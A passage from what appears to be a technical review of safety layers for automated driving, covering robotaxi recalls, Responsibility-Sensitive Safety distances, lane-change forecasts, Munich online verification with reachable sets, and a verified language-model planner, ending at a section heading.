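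Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) attributes the crash to an "inaccurately confident prediction". The error could occur when the robotaxi was going faster than 40 mph and another vehicle edged out of a driveway and then stopped. The planner chose a path based on the prediction and could not correct the path in time.

A reasonable driver might also expect a car edging out of a driveway to keep going. The forecast was dangerous because it was so confident, since a planner that gave some weight to the car stopping would have had a reason not to steer toward it. This resembles the overconfidence that Huang and Barbu found in small networks, though the filing does not give the prediction's probability or the reason for its confidence.

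The speed threshold probably reflects stopping distance. With a half-second response time and braking at 6 m/s², a car needs about 22 meters to stop from 30 mph and 36 meters from 40 mph. Each half second spent following the wrong forecast at 40 mph adds another 9 meters. At lower speeds, the robotaxi could presumably correct its forecast in time to stop.

An envelope calculated without the forecast would have allowed for the car staying where it was. It would have forbidden any path through that space, so the robotaxi could not have steered right as it did. If the car did remain in the shoulder lane, as Zoox says, the robotaxi would probably have passed it safely by keeping to its own lane. Relying on the forecast that the car would move was the same error as accepting the forecast that the gray car on the motorway will leave.

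Under the RSS right-of-way rule, the envelope would not have required the robotaxi to slow down as long as the other car could still stop before entering the lane. That depends on the other car's speed, which the company describes inconsistently. In its recall filing, it describes vehicles that creep forward, but in its press statement, it says this car was "quickly approaching". If the driver takes 2 seconds to respond and then brakes at 4 m/s², a car creeping at 1 m/s stops within about 2 meters, while a car moving at 5 m/s needs about 13 meters.

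If the rules also assume that the driver accelerates at 2 m/s² during the response time, even the creeping car needs 9 meters. A robotaxi with that setting would have to slow down for almost every car waiting at a driveway. Designers can avoid this by assuming less acceleration, but the guarantee then doesn't cover a driver who suddenly accelerates. The ban on steering toward the car holds under any of these assumptions.

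Zoox stopped all its driverless cars after the crash. Two days later, it resumed service on slower roads after finding in simulation that the fault occurred only above 40 mph. By April 17, all 270 affected vehicles had new software. The filing does not describe what the update changed. It also does not mention a safety check separate from the planner, so outsiders cannot tell whether such a check was missing, failed to react or reacted too late.

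### When the planner and the safety layer share a forecast

A second layer reduces risk only to the extent that it fails at different times from the first. Suppose a planner makes a dangerous mistake in one of every 1,000 difficult encounters, and a safety layer misses one of every 100 such mistakes. If the failures are independent, both layers fail in one encounter in 100,000. If both use the same forecast and the forecast causes the mistake, the safety layer may miss nearly all of them, and the risk remains close to one in 1,000.

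Bansal and colleagues allow learned inputs in a safety layer only if those inputs do not depend on the function the layer guards, which excludes this arrangement. The 2022 filing does not say whether the reflexive planner made its own prediction or took one from the main planner, so it may have met that condition in part. But it did act on a prediction about the Prius, and if the main planner used the same prediction, both planners relied on the same mistake.

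In a later Cruise crash, on March 23, 2023, a driverless car ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the car had seen both sections as the bus pulled out from a stop, but the rear section then hid the front one. As the bus slowed, the software wrongly assumed that the hidden front was still moving forward and that the rear would follow it, so the car began to brake too late.

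The RSS following distance would have used only the measured distance and speed of the bus's rear, which was directly ahead, so the prediction about the hidden section would not have affected the required gap. If Cruise's software contained such a check, it either relied on the same wrong estimate of the bus's motion or used a gap that was too small. The filing doesn't specify which, or whether there was a check at all. Cruise updated the software in all 300 affected cars two days later.

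The same prediction error can also affect several cars. On December 11, 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backward at an angle, partly in the next lane. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions were minor. Waymo reported in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) that the software could mispredict the motion of a vehicle towed this way. Waymo calls the situation exceptionally rare, which is surely right, but cars running identical software will tend to repeat an error whenever the situation recurs, so their errors are not independent even if the average error rate is low.

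There is still a serious argument for letting a safety layer use forecasts. A car that prepared for everything oncoming traffic could do would often have to wait a very long time to turn left. Cruise's forecasts presumably made many of its 123,560 turns possible, and most of those forecasts must have been good enough.

The case for checking use is stronger for the decision to turn than for the emergency response. The planner can use the forecast to choose a promising moment to turn, while a separate layer checks that the car will still have a safe way out if the forecast is wrong. Once the car has entered the oncoming lanes, it may have no option that is safe whether the other vehicle turns or goes straight, so a check that starts only then may be too late.

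### Braking for a collision that is not coming

Safety layers that brake in response to a forecast also produce false alarms. NHTSA opened an investigation into Cruise in December 2022 after three rear-end collisions in which a Cruise car braked hard as another road user approached quickly from behind. All three cars had a safety driver on board.

The investigation ended with a recall of all 1,194 Cruise cars in the United States. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) gives three possible causes of the unexpected braking. The software could mispredict the path of a vehicle or cyclist close behind, measure that road user's position less precisely because it was near, or react wrongly to a supposed danger ahead. Cruise identified eight collisions between June 2021 and October 2023 that might be related. NHTSA analyzed 7,632 reports of hard braking and found 10 crashes with four injuries,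 according to ABC News' *US closes one of 2 probes into behavior of GM Cruise autonomous vehicles after recall*.

That is one crash for roughly every 760 reports. Some of the braking was presumably justified, and the total includes many cases with nobody close behind, so this ratio does not measure the risk of a false alarm. Cruise disagreed with NHTSA's conclusion and presented data showing that its cars braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers, but it filed the recall to close the investigation. The crashes still confirm the danger of needless braking that the calculated example suggested.

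A wrong prediction about a vehicle behind should rarely cause braking. If a motorcycle approaches too fast from behind in the same lane, braking brings it closer. RSS makes the rear vehicle responsible for following distance, and when vehicles are side by side, it restricts only sideways motion. An RSS check would therefore not have ordered the first kind of braking on Cruise's list, but it also would not have prevented it as long as the braking stayed within the limit.

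In April 2024, motorcycles rear-ended two Zoox test vehicles within four days. In Las Vegas, the software braked too hard for a cyclist alongside while a motorcyclist was apparently trying to overtake. In San Francisco, a motorcycle riding between lanes came up quickly and crossed behind the test vehicle from left to right. The software "incorrectly anticipated a collision" and braked, according to Zoox's recall filing. Both riders were injured, Shepardson reported for Reuters. Zoox's preliminary view was that neither problem was a defect, because the situations were rare and the consequences mild, but it filed a recall in March 2025.

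Developers therefore cannot solve the problem by making the safety layer react to every predicted danger. Cruise reported that it reduced unexpected braking through a series of updates to perception, prediction and planning. Braking only gently on a forecast, as in the calculated example, would have helped less with the motorcycles because they were already very close.

### A similar recall in 2026

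Some of the automated-driving recalls of 2026 were unrelated to forecasts of other drivers. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo's November recalls concerned closed freeway lanes and police hand signals. Zoox filed *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* after a robotaxi drove into a smoke-covered fire scene.

A recall by Avride resembles the three crashes much more closely. The company operates automated cars with human supervisors in Dallas and Austin, some of them for Uber. In May 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation covering 16 crashes, with one alleged minor injury. Videos showed cars changing lanes into vehicles alongside, failing to slow for vehicles ahead and hitting objects that stuck out into the road. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) says this may indicate "inappropriate assertiveness", which would also fairly describe the Google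 car's attempt to move in front of the bus.

An April 2026 crash was almost a repeat of the Google case. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, a copy of the regulator's crash data, describes an Avride car in Austin that found a work truck blocking the right lane. The car signaled, moved left at 11 mph and hit the side of a pickup driving straight in the left lane. It is unclear from the report whether the software missed the pickup, expected it to yield or misjudged the space. If the software did detect the pickup, a sideways safety distance calculated from the pickup's measured position would have stopped the maneuver.

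Avride recalled the software in 223 cars in August. Avride's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) says that the system could make "inaccurate lateral maneuvers with high confidence", which resembles the wording of the Zoox filing. But it attributes the confidence to the maneuvers and does not say that a forecast was wrong. It also says that the human supervisors sometimes had too little warning to intervene. A car moving sideways at 1 m/s with 1.5 meters to spare makes contact in 1.5 seconds, about the time an attentive driver needs to react.

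Google and Cruise improved their predictions, whereas Avride released updates between January and March 2026 that limited sideways maneuvers and blocked lane changes when the software identified a potential conflict. A later update warns the supervisor of an impending collision. Avride's approach is closer to a safety envelope, but the filing does not explain how the software identifies a conflict. A check that compares measured gaps with required distances can stop a lane change based on a wrong forecast, but a check that uses the same forecast will probably find no conflict.

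## LC-RSS: adding a lane-change forecast to the safety distances

Experienced drivers often anticipate a lane change and make room before the other car has moved. A safety check based only on measured distances and speeds cannot do this. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024) therefore combine RSS with lane-change forecasts in *LC-RSS* (lane-change RSS), a planner for the ego vehicle's own lane changes. It predicts which surrounding vehicles will change lanes and recommends a fuel-saving path that accounts for those predictions.

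According to the abstract, the forecasts "could enhance the safety constraints" of RSS, and simulations showed safer recommended paths and faster urban traffic. The abstract gives no figures for either result and does not name the predictor, state the altered constraints or describe how the simulated drivers behaved.

Five of the six LC-RSS authors had published a lane-change predictor the year before. *A Data-Driven Long-Term Prediction Method of Mandatory and Discretionary Lane Change* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses a transformer to separate drivers who have to change lanes from those who choose to and those who stay. A driver heading for an exit has a reason to change lanes long before the car moves sideways, so these labels can give earlier warnings. But the labels do not include the direction of the lane change, and a safety constraint depends on which lane the vehicle will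 enter. If LC-RSS uses this predictor, it must get the direction from another source, such as the vehicle's route.

The abstract also doesn't specify whether forecasts can remove constraints or only add them, and the RSS guarantee holds only if they never remove one. The word "enhance" suggests adding. Removing some constraints would easily explain the faster traffic, because an ego vehicle that treats a departing neighbor's space as free can change lanes sooner. But a good forecast can also save time under unchanged rules by helping the planner pick a better gap.

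### Why added constraints keep the guarantee

The proof by Strauss and Mitsch covers every motion that RSS permits. A planner that accepts only motions permitted by both RSS and the forecast still chooses from among those motions, so the proof covers it too.

For distances, this means using the larger of two values:

required gap = max(d_RSS, d_forecast)

The software calculates d_RSS from measured motion, and it calculates d_forecast as if the predicted maneuver had already begun. In the calculated example, an ego vehicle moving left at 1 m/s needs 1.41 meters beside a car that is keeping its lane. If that car is predicted to move toward the ego vehicle at the same speed, d_forecast is 2.66 meters, so the ego vehicle stops moving over earlier. If that forecast is wrong, the ego vehicle loses some time. If the car is predicted to move away, d_forecast is only 0.40 meters, but the required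 gap stays at 1.41 meters. Reducing the gap to 0.40 meters would allow the collision in that example.

Removing a constraint is also dangerous when one car follows another. Suppose both are traveling at 30 m/s and RSS requires 79 meters between them. The predictor predicts that the front car will leave the lane, so the software drops the following distance and lets the ego vehicle close the gap to 20 meters. The front car instead stays in the lane and brakes at 8 m/s². The ego vehicle holds its speed for half a second, brakes at 4 m/s², and hits the front car 2.7 seconds after the front car started braking, at a relative speed of 13 m/s (47 km/h). To avoid the collision, it would have to brake at more than 7.3 m/s², nearly twice the rate assumed in the RSS distance.

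RSS takes priority over any added constraint that conflicts with it. If the predictor forecasts that a car will move in from the side, the planner may have to speed up to get clear of it just as RSS requires braking for the car ahead. No motion satisfies both, and the proof depends only on the RSS requirement.

The software also has to keep checking measured distances while it carries out a plan. A planner preparing a four-second lane change must make assumptions about where other cars will be by the end of it. Reachable-set methods allow for every position those cars could lawfully reach, but most planners allow for fewer. A check that uses only the assumed positions can fail if a car moves outside them.

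### Assumptions inside merge planners

Planners without any learned part make such assumptions too. *Safe and Personalizable Logical Guidance for Trajectory Planning of Autonomous Driving* (2024) notes that RSS is difficult to build into trajectory planning, and that many developers use it only as an extra check. In *A Rule-Compliance Path Planner for Lane-Merge Scenarios Based on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2024), Lin, Javanmardi and colleagues at the University of Tokyo did build it in, using the RSS distances to decide where the ego vehicle may merge. *eRSS-RAMP*, from the same group, also covers emergency maneuvers.

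When the ego vehicle merges ahead of another car, both planners cautiously assume that the other car accelerates as hard as it can during the first half of the lane change. When the ego vehicle merges behind another car, they assume that the car holds its speed. A car that slows down at 2 m/s² during a 4-second lane change ends up 16 meters farther back than the planner assumed. In both designs, RSS can override the planner's commands, which should catch this kind of error if the RSS distances are correct.

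However, both papers print a sideways formula that can make the required gap much too small. The Tokyo version always counts the neighbor's braking distance as movement away from the ego vehicle, where the original RSS formula counts it as movement toward the ego vehicle. The change is correct only if the neighbor is moving away. For two cars converging at 1 m/s, with the values from the calculated example, the Tokyo version gives a required gap of 1.15 meters instead of 2.66, although the cars may need 2.56 meters to stop their sideways motion. The papers do not show whether the simulation software contains the same error.

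The planners handle expected cooperation more safely. The ego vehicle can ask another car by radio to slow down or speed up to make room. If the other car does not respond, the ego vehicle must follow the rules for uncooperative traffic and, if it finds no gap, stop before the merging lane ends. The required distances therefore do not shrink when the expected help does not come.

*eRSS-RAMP* reports that, with messages, its planner's merge was 53 percent shorter and took 73.5 percent less time than an earlier planner's. Without messages, the reductions were 20 and 63 percent, and the ego vehicle sped up to about 30 m/s to merge, although the other car's target speed was 22 m/s. Lin and colleagues report similar headline gains for their lane-merge planner, but acknowledge that without messages it merged so close to the other car that the maneuver might be too aggressive. Each comparison used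 one merge with one other car, and neither included a car that ignored a request.

### A learned choice under fixed rules

A merging and lane-change policy from Karlsruhe offers better evidence that forecasts can help without loosening the rules. Wang, Fernandez and Stiller trained it to imitate the choices of drivers in the highD and exiD recordings, as described in *High-Level Decision Making for Automated Highway Driving via Behavior Cloning*. For each option, such as merging ahead of a particular car, the policy runs 500 short simulations with varied guesses about what the other drivers will do, then scores the option on progress, comfort, politeness and risk. Risk is the share of runs in which the ego vehicle has to brake in an emergency because it has lost its RSS distance. A formula with learned weights combines the scores, and the policy picks the option with the best combined score.

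The learned part only chooses among options. The ego vehicle may move sideways only while it has the required distance to the cars ahead and behind in the target lane. If it loses that distance, it moves back and brakes. In one simulated merge, merging ahead of one car at first had an 86 percent chance of success and a 12 percent risk of emergency braking. As that driver's intention became clearer and the merging lane ran out, the risk rose, and the policy switched to merging behind the car.

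In 1,000 simulated merges in dense traffic, a simple rule-based policy that aimed for the nearest gap led to 181 emergency brakings. The learned policy led to 22 and merged in 6.2 seconds on average, compared with 8.1 for the rule-based policy. A version that rejected options with more than a 20 percent risk led to 11 and took 6.6 seconds.

Wang and colleagues also simulated 1,500 scenes in which the ego vehicle could change lanes freely, once with ordinary drivers and once with 20 percent of the drivers aggressive. The table shows the number of emergency brakings.

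| Other drivers | Always keep lane | Rule-based lane changes | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| 20% aggressive | 26 | 23 | 6 |

The 11 emergencies among ordinary drivers happened when two cars moved into the same lane from opposite sides. Each lane change was safe when it started, and the RSS rules used in the test did not cover the two together. The learned policy avoided these emergencies by predicting the other car's lane change and abandoning its own early, so the forecast acted as an added constraint. Even with this constraint, the learned policy made slightly more progress than either alternative. Faster traffic in the LC-RSS simulations therefore does not by itself show that LC-RSS removed any constraints.

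These results probably overstate the policy's performance, because the simulated drivers followed the same kinds of behavioral models that the policy uses to predict them. The policy had to estimate each driver's settings, such as preferred speed and following distance, but it was not tested with drivers who behaved entirely differently. The aggressive drivers made the test harder by following only 0.3 seconds behind other cars and cutting in dangerously.

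### Loosening the rules to match human driving

The Karlsruhe paper also proposes a looser version of RSS. Assuming the front car brakes at no more than 10 m/s² and the rear car at no less than 8 m/s², only 76 percent of 12,380 human lane changes in highD met the required distances, though none of the lane changes led to a crash. The researchers argue that drivers rarely brake fully without a reason, which is usually the vehicle ahead of them.

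If the ego vehicle can detect that next vehicle, the software calculates how hard the car in between would have to brake to avoid hitting it. It uses this rate as the assumed maximum, but never less than 5 or more than 10 m/s². With this change, 92 percent of the human lane changes met the rules. The recordings partly support the idea, since only 6 of 107,613 vehicles braked harder than 5 m/s², all of them to avoid the vehicle in front.

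This is relaxing use with a hand-written forecast, and it can greatly shorten the required distance. Suppose both cars are traveling at 30 m/s, and the ego vehicle accelerates at 2 m/s² during a response time of 0.4 seconds, then brakes at 8 m/s². The ego vehicle needs 26 meters if the front car may brake at 10 m/s², but only 2 meters if the front car brakes no harder than 5 m/s². If the ego vehicle is 10 meters behind and the front car brakes at 10 m/s² for debris on the road, they collide. Even if the ego vehicle holds its speed during the response time and then brakes at 8 m/s², it hits the front car at a relative speed of about 7 m/s (26 km/h).

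Wang and colleagues state that their assumption holds only if no pedestrian, vehicle or other obstacle can suddenly come between the two vehicles ahead. If one does, the ego vehicle must abandon the lane change, but in the example it would be too late to do so. They recommend the looser distances only for merging and very sparse traffic, where the software can easily check this condition, and they did not use them in the free lane-change tests.

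### Safe distances as an input to the predictor

RSS distances can also serve as inputs to a learned predictor. In *SafeCast*, Liao, Kong and colleagues (2025) gave a motion predictor these distances along with each vehicle's position, speed and acceleration. They tested it on four sets of recorded traffic. On highD, its average position error over horizons of 1 to 5 seconds was 0.29 meters, while the best earlier model in their comparison had an error of 0.39 meters.

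The RSS distances probably account for only a small part of this accuracy. On NGSIM, a set of American highway recordings, the full model's error at 5 seconds was 2.89 meters. Removing the part of the network that relates safe distances to the positions of nearby vehicles raised the error to 3.02 meters, while removing separate predictions for different maneuvers raised it to 3.70 meters. The first removal also took out some information about positions, so it does not isolate the effect of RSS.

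Liao and colleagues argue that the safety distances make the predictions "inherently safety-compliant". Compliance is a questionable goal for a predictor, because the ego vehicle most needs warning of drivers who are about to break the rules. A network trained to expect safe distances may be slower to predict a reckless cut-in. In one example scene, the version with RSS correctly predicts that a driver will stay in lane, while the version without it predicts an unsafe lane change. The same tendency would be harmful if the driver did cut in. The paper does not report accuracy separately for such cases.

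SafeCast's distances would also make a poor safety envelope. The model estimates braking and acceleration limits from recorded driving, which contains few emergencies. In the printed sideways formula, one car accelerates away from the other during the response time, so it does not give a worst-case distance. Neither problem necessarily hurts the predictor, because a network can learn from any number related to what drivers do. A planner that uses SafeCast would still need a separate safety check with properly calculated distances.

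### No test with deliberately wrong forecasts

All of these results come from simulations or recorded traffic.

| Design | Learned part | Test | Exposure to wrong forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LC-RSS | Lane-change predictor that informs the planner | Simulated urban traffic | Not described in the abstract |
| *eRSS-RAMP* and the lane-merge planner | None | A few simulated maneuvers | No learned forecasts to get wrong |
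| Karlsruhe policy | Choice of lane or gap | Thousands of simulated scenes | Ordinary errors, plus aggressive drivers |
| SafeCast | The predictor itself | Four sets of recordings | Position errors, with no planner acting on them |

Drivers in recorded traffic cannot react when the ego vehicle departs from what it did in the recording. This matters little when researchers measure only a predictor's accuracy, as with SafeCast, but accuracy does not show what happens when a planner acts on the forecasts. Simulated drivers can react, but only in the ways their programmers provided for. If they always notice a merging car, a planner that relies on cooperation will look safer than it is.

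Naumann and colleagues deliberately made forecasts wrong in a 2018 simulation. Neither the LC-RSS abstract nor the four papers on the other designs report such a test. A similar test of LC-RSS could reverse its lane-change forecasts and count how often the ego vehicle comes closer to other cars than the original RSS distances allow. If forecasts only add constraints, reversing them may make the ego vehicle slower and more hesitant but should not cause additional violations. If forecasts can also remove constraints, the ego vehicle will sometimes move into space that another car still occupies.

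## Online verification in Munich: every lawful move and a prepared escape

In *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, Pek and Althoff of the Technical University of Munich tested a safety layer with a deliberately bad planner. The planner drove a BMW test car at random speeds and wove from side to side. They put a foam car in the BMW's lane, and the planner accelerated to about 10 m/s without reacting to it. The safety layer then braked and stopped the BMW directly in front of the foam car.

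The method is called online verification because the software checks every plan while the car is driving, before the car carries it out. *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (Althoff and Dolan, 2014) demonstrated an early version in test drives at Carnegie Mellon University. The verifier calculates every move other road users could lawfully make, rather than predicting which ones they will make. The ego vehicle may proceed only while it has an escape that avoids all of those moves.

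### One verification cycle

The planner first proposes a trajectory, meaning a path together with the speed at each point. It can use any forecast to do so. The verifier then takes four steps:

1. It calculates the reachable set of every road user in view from their measured position and speed, physical limits and traffic rules. The Munich group calls this set-based prediction.
2. It works out how far the ego vehicle can follow the proposed trajectory and still have an escape.
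3. From that point, it plans the escape, called a fail-safe trajectory. The ego vehicle brakes if braking is enough, and otherwise swerves into a free lane or onto the shoulder.
4. It accepts the plan if the first part and the escape both stay clear of the reachable sets and the escape ends in a safe state. Otherwise, the ego vehicle carries out the escape from the previous cycle.

Staying clear means that, for every moment t until the end of the escape and every other road user b,

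O_ego(t) ∩ O_b(t) = ∅.

Here O_b(t) is the area that road user b could occupy at time t, and O_ego(t) is the area the ego vehicle could occupy, allowing for small steering and braking errors. The symbol ∅ means the two areas share no points.

The escape must also end in a state where the ego vehicle can remain safe indefinitely, such as standing still where stopping is allowed or following another car with enough room to brake. Otherwise, the ego vehicle could avoid every collision for five seconds and then be unable to avoid one.

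The proof is by induction. The ego vehicle starts at a standstill and stays there until a plan passes the check. Once it is carrying out a verified plan, it gains a new escape if the next proposal passes. If the proposal fails, it can still use the old escape, which the verifier has already checked against every lawful move. The ego vehicle is therefore safe in either case, and the same argument applies to the next cycle.

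This is checking use because the forecast influences only the proposal, so a wrong forecast does not affect the proof. In the motorway example, the planner predicts that the gray car will leave its lane and proposes moving into that lane. The gray car could lawfully stay, so the verifier accepts the proposal only up to the last point from which the ego vehicle can still avoid the gray car. If the gray car leaves, its new position changes its reachable set, and the next proposal can go further. If it stays, the ego vehicle carries out the escape.

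Pek and Althoff start the escape as late as possible because designers usually want safety systems to intervene only when they must, but a late escape may require hard braking or steering. Swerving can often start later than braking. With the limits they set for the BMW, a car following another at 13.9 m/s needs a gap of 9 meters to escape by braking, but only about 4 meters to escape by swerving into a free lane.

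In *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, Pek, Koschi and Althoff suggest storing the latest escape in a separate, redundant memory so that the car can still carry it out if the verifier's computer fails. Their prototype modules have only a few thousand lines of code, so it is practical to check the code itself with automatic tools.

### How fast a neighbor's reachable set grows

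Suppose the gray car is driving beside the ego vehicle at 30 m/s and can accelerate at up to 8 m/s² in any direction, the limit Pek and colleagues use for vehicles. After t seconds, it could be up to ½ × 8 × t² = 4t² meters from where it would have been at constant speed. The table shows the results in meters. The stretches of road include the car's length of 5 meters, and the last column also limits the car to a top speed of 36 m/s.

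| Time | Farthest sideways movement | Stretch of road it could occupy | Stretch with a top speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 4 | 13 | 13 |
| 2 s | 16 | 37 | 31 |
| 3 s | 36 | 77 | 57 |

If both cars are 2 meters wide and centered in 3.75-meter lanes, the gray car's reachable set touches the ego vehicle after 0.66 seconds and covers the full width of the ego vehicle's lane after 1.1 seconds. The ego vehicle cannot escape by braking, since at 8 m/s² it would move back less than 2 meters relative to the gray car in the first 0.66 seconds. If the verifier used only physical limits, the ego vehicle could never drive beside another car.

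Traffic rules make the sets smaller. Pek and colleagues assume that other vehicles stop accelerating at a set top speed, change only into lanes with the same direction of travel, and do not reverse. Naumann and colleagues add that the Munich sets exclude behavior that would make the other driver solely responsible for a collision, such as swerving into a car alongside. The gray car's lawful set therefore ends before it reaches the ego vehicle. A lane change well ahead of the ego vehicle is lawful and remains in the set.

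Safety beside another car therefore depends on that car obeying the law, as it does in RSS. With Intel's limit of 0.2 m/s² on sideways acceleration, the gray car would not reach the lane line for 3 seconds. Pek and Althoff criticize RSS for assuming that others follow common-sense rules, but their own sets depend on a similar assumption. Their method has a clearer advantage in checking a complete escape against all lawful moves, whereas RSS chooses evasive maneuvers using its naive prediction.

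### When a driver breaks an assumed rule

If a driver breaks a rule, the verifier drops that rule for that driver only. For example, if an oncoming car crosses into the ego vehicle's lane, the verifier stops assuming that the oncoming car will keep to its own side, and that car's reachable set spreads across the road. In a simulation by Pek and colleagues, a pedestrian crossed against a red light 20 meters ahead of a car traveling at 13.8 m/s, and the car avoided a collision by carrying out its prepared escape.

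That will not always work, because the verifier proved the stored escape safe only against lawful moves. When a driver breaks a rule, the escape may pass through that driver's enlarged set of possible positions. The verifier then has to find a new escape, and there may not be one. Pek and Althoff reply that if a collision happens, the records can prove that another road user broke the rules. Such proof helps the manufacturer in court without protecting the passengers.

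Pek, Zahn and Althoff, in *Verifying the Safety of Lane Change Maneuvers of Self-driving Vehicles*, examine three kinds of misbehavior that can endanger a lane change already under way. The car ahead or behind may also change lanes, a car from a third lane may enter the same gap, or the car behind may accelerate to close it. If a car moves in ahead, the ego vehicle looks for a braking maneuver that restores the safe distances within a set time.

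The researchers also consider an ego vehicle caught between a car ahead that keeps braking and a car behind that keeps accelerating. If the ego vehicle keeps its distance from the car ahead, the driver behind will be legally at fault for the crash. The researchers recommend that the ego vehicle also be allowed to drive at the average of the other two cars' speeds. This would soften the impact from behind but might cause a collision with the car ahead, so they want lawmakers to clarify the rules for this case.

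### Staged tests and recorded traffic

The BMW avoided a collision in all 127 of Pek and Althoff's driving experiments, at speeds of up to 15 m/s. In one scenario, a simulated car cut in and braked hard, and the BMW swerved onto the shoulder. In another, a foam pedestrian stood at the edge of the lane while the software simulated it stepping out, and the BMW swerved into the next lane and then stopped. Verification took 13 to 26 milliseconds in the three scenarios they describe. The tests show that a real car can carry out the escapes, but Pek and Althoff acknowledge that the traffic was simple.

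They therefore also recorded four drives in afternoon commuter traffic on a 17-kilometer route between two BMW sites in and near Munich. A person drove, and the software later checked whether it could have verified the driver's steering and acceleration at each moment. On the drive with the most interventions, it verified 6,056 of 6,157 attempts and rejected the other 101, or 1.6 percent. Pek and Althoff examined each rejection by hand.

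| Cause of rejection | Number | Their judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the car ahead | 26 | Justified |
| High uncertainty about the surroundings | 18 | Justified |
| Pedestrian suddenly entering the lane | 3 | Justified |
| Right-of-way rules missing from the software | 33 | Unjustified |
| Failure of the optimization software | 14 | Unjustified |
| Vehicle leaving the mapped area | 7 | Unjustified |

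By this count, 47 rejections were justified and 54 were not. The 47 include 18 cases of high uncertainty that could reasonably go in either group. A verifier has to allow for what the sensors cannot determine, but many of these interventions would feel like needless braking to a passenger. If all 18 are counted as false alarms, 72 of the 101 rejections were unjustified.

If that drive took the average time of 23 minutes, the BMW would have spent about 23 seconds carrying out escapes. The longest unjustified escape would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30 percent. At the average speed of 12.3 m/s, that means braking at about 2 m/s², which most passengers would probably feel, although Pek and Althoff think they would not immediately notice. A driver behind who reacts after 1.5 seconds would end up more than 5 meters closer to the car.

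The software never braked on these drives, so we can't tell how other drivers would have responded if it had. The person driving also had the right of way on most of the route, and merging into dense traffic would probably have led to more rejections.

*The accident preventers* (2020), a TUM press release, describes a later study by Pek, Manzinger, Koschi and Althoff, also based on traffic recorded in Munich. The software calculated where road users could move over the next three to six seconds, using simplified models of cars and pedestrians that can move more freely than real ones. These models are faster to compute, and their reachable sets still include every movement a real road user could make. Althoff said that the software prevented accidents without making the car drive worse, but the release gives no figures for either claim.

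### Learning to change lanes with a verifier

A verifier can also limit what a learning program tries. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction*, Krasowski, Wang and Althoff trained programs by trial and error to choose between changing left, changing right and staying in lane. They built each task by removing one vehicle from the highD recordings. The program then had to reach the place where that vehicle had ended up, usually about 12 seconds later.

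Before each choice, the verifier removed every action it could not prove safe. If none remained, a cruise control proven to keep a safe distance took over. This meets the condition that Wan and colleagues set for a checker. The table shows the results on new recordings for two types of neural network, an LSTM and a simpler one without memory.

| Network | Verifier | Scenarios with a collision it caused | Scenarios in which it reached the goal |
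|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | No | 1.3% | 95.0% |
| Simpler network | No | 0.8% | 97.1% |
| LSTM | Yes | 0% | 87.5% |
| Simpler network | Yes | 0% | 75.4% |

The verifier prevented all the collisions that the programs would otherwise have caused, but the programs reached their goals less often with it. The study excludes scenarios in which another vehicle hit the ego vehicle from behind, because recorded vehicles cannot react to it. This is reasonable, but the count of zero collisions doesn't cover rear-end collisions caused by needless braking.

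Programs trained with the verifier and then run without it were far more dangerous than programs that had never had it. They collided in 23 percent of scenarios when they used the LSTM and 27 percent when they used the simpler network. They had never experienced a dangerous situation in training, so they had not learned to avoid one. A planner trained behind a safety layer therefore still needs that layer after training.

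Programs trained without the verifier and then tested with it caused no collisions and reached the goal in 87 percent of scenarios. Training with the verifier took 16 times as long overall, although it needed only a third as many steps. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Invariably Safe Braking Sets*, by Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff, extends the approach to lane changes and intersections in cities.

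### A language model as the planner

*SanDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) replaces the planner with a large language model, GPT-4o, which receives a written description of the traffic and ranks three maneuvers. The software translates each maneuver into a logical formula, such as "the ego vehicle eventually stays in the right-hand lane", and checks whether any motion satisfies the formula without a collision. The ego vehicle carries out the highest-ranked maneuver that passes.

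In one scene, a user had told the model to drive faster as the car approached an intersection. The model's first choice was to accelerate into the right-hand lane. The verifier rejected this after finding that no such motion could avoid the vehicle ahead for more than about 2.4 seconds. It also rejected the second choice, changing lanes at the same speed, but accepted the third, slowing down in the current lane.

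The study also compared reachable sets with forecasts. One version of the verifier avoided every position that other vehicles could reach, while another avoided only their most likely positions, assuming they held their speed. Some versions also had to follow three German traffic rules: keep a safe distance, do not brake abruptly without reason, and obey the speed limit. The table shows the results of 30 six-second simulations in dense traffic on a four-lane highway.

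| What the verifier used | Runs without a collision | Time spent on emergency actions | Average distance in completed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 22 | 6.8% | 94 m |
| Forecast and traffic rules | 29 | 25.0% | 68 m |
| Reachable sets | 30 | 7.4% | 89 m |
| Reachable sets and traffic rules | 30 | 26.9% | 70 m |

An earlier language-model planner without such verification completed only 16 of its 30 runs. Checking plans against a forecast helped, but 8 runs still ended in collisions because other vehicles did not hold their speed. With reachable sets, no runs ended in collisions, and the ego vehicle covered only about 5 percent less distance. This is good evidence that a verifier should not depend on a forecast, although it comes from only ten starting situations, each repeated three times.

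The comparison may understate how restrictive the reachable sets are, because the verifier's time horizon was 1.6 seconds with sets and 3 seconds with forecasts. The sets also made needless braking more common. Without the traffic rules, the ego vehicle complied with the ban on abrupt braking for an average of 14 of the 30 time steps, compared with 20 when the verifier used a forecast.

Adding the traffic rules reduced the distance much more than switching to reachable sets did. Lin and colleagues explain that most simulations began with the ego vehicle too close to the car ahead, so it had to brake first. GPT-4o took 5.6 seconds on average to answer, which is far too slow for traffic. A smaller model took 0.67 seconds, and the verification took 0.03 seconds.

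### Caution, traffic rules and perception

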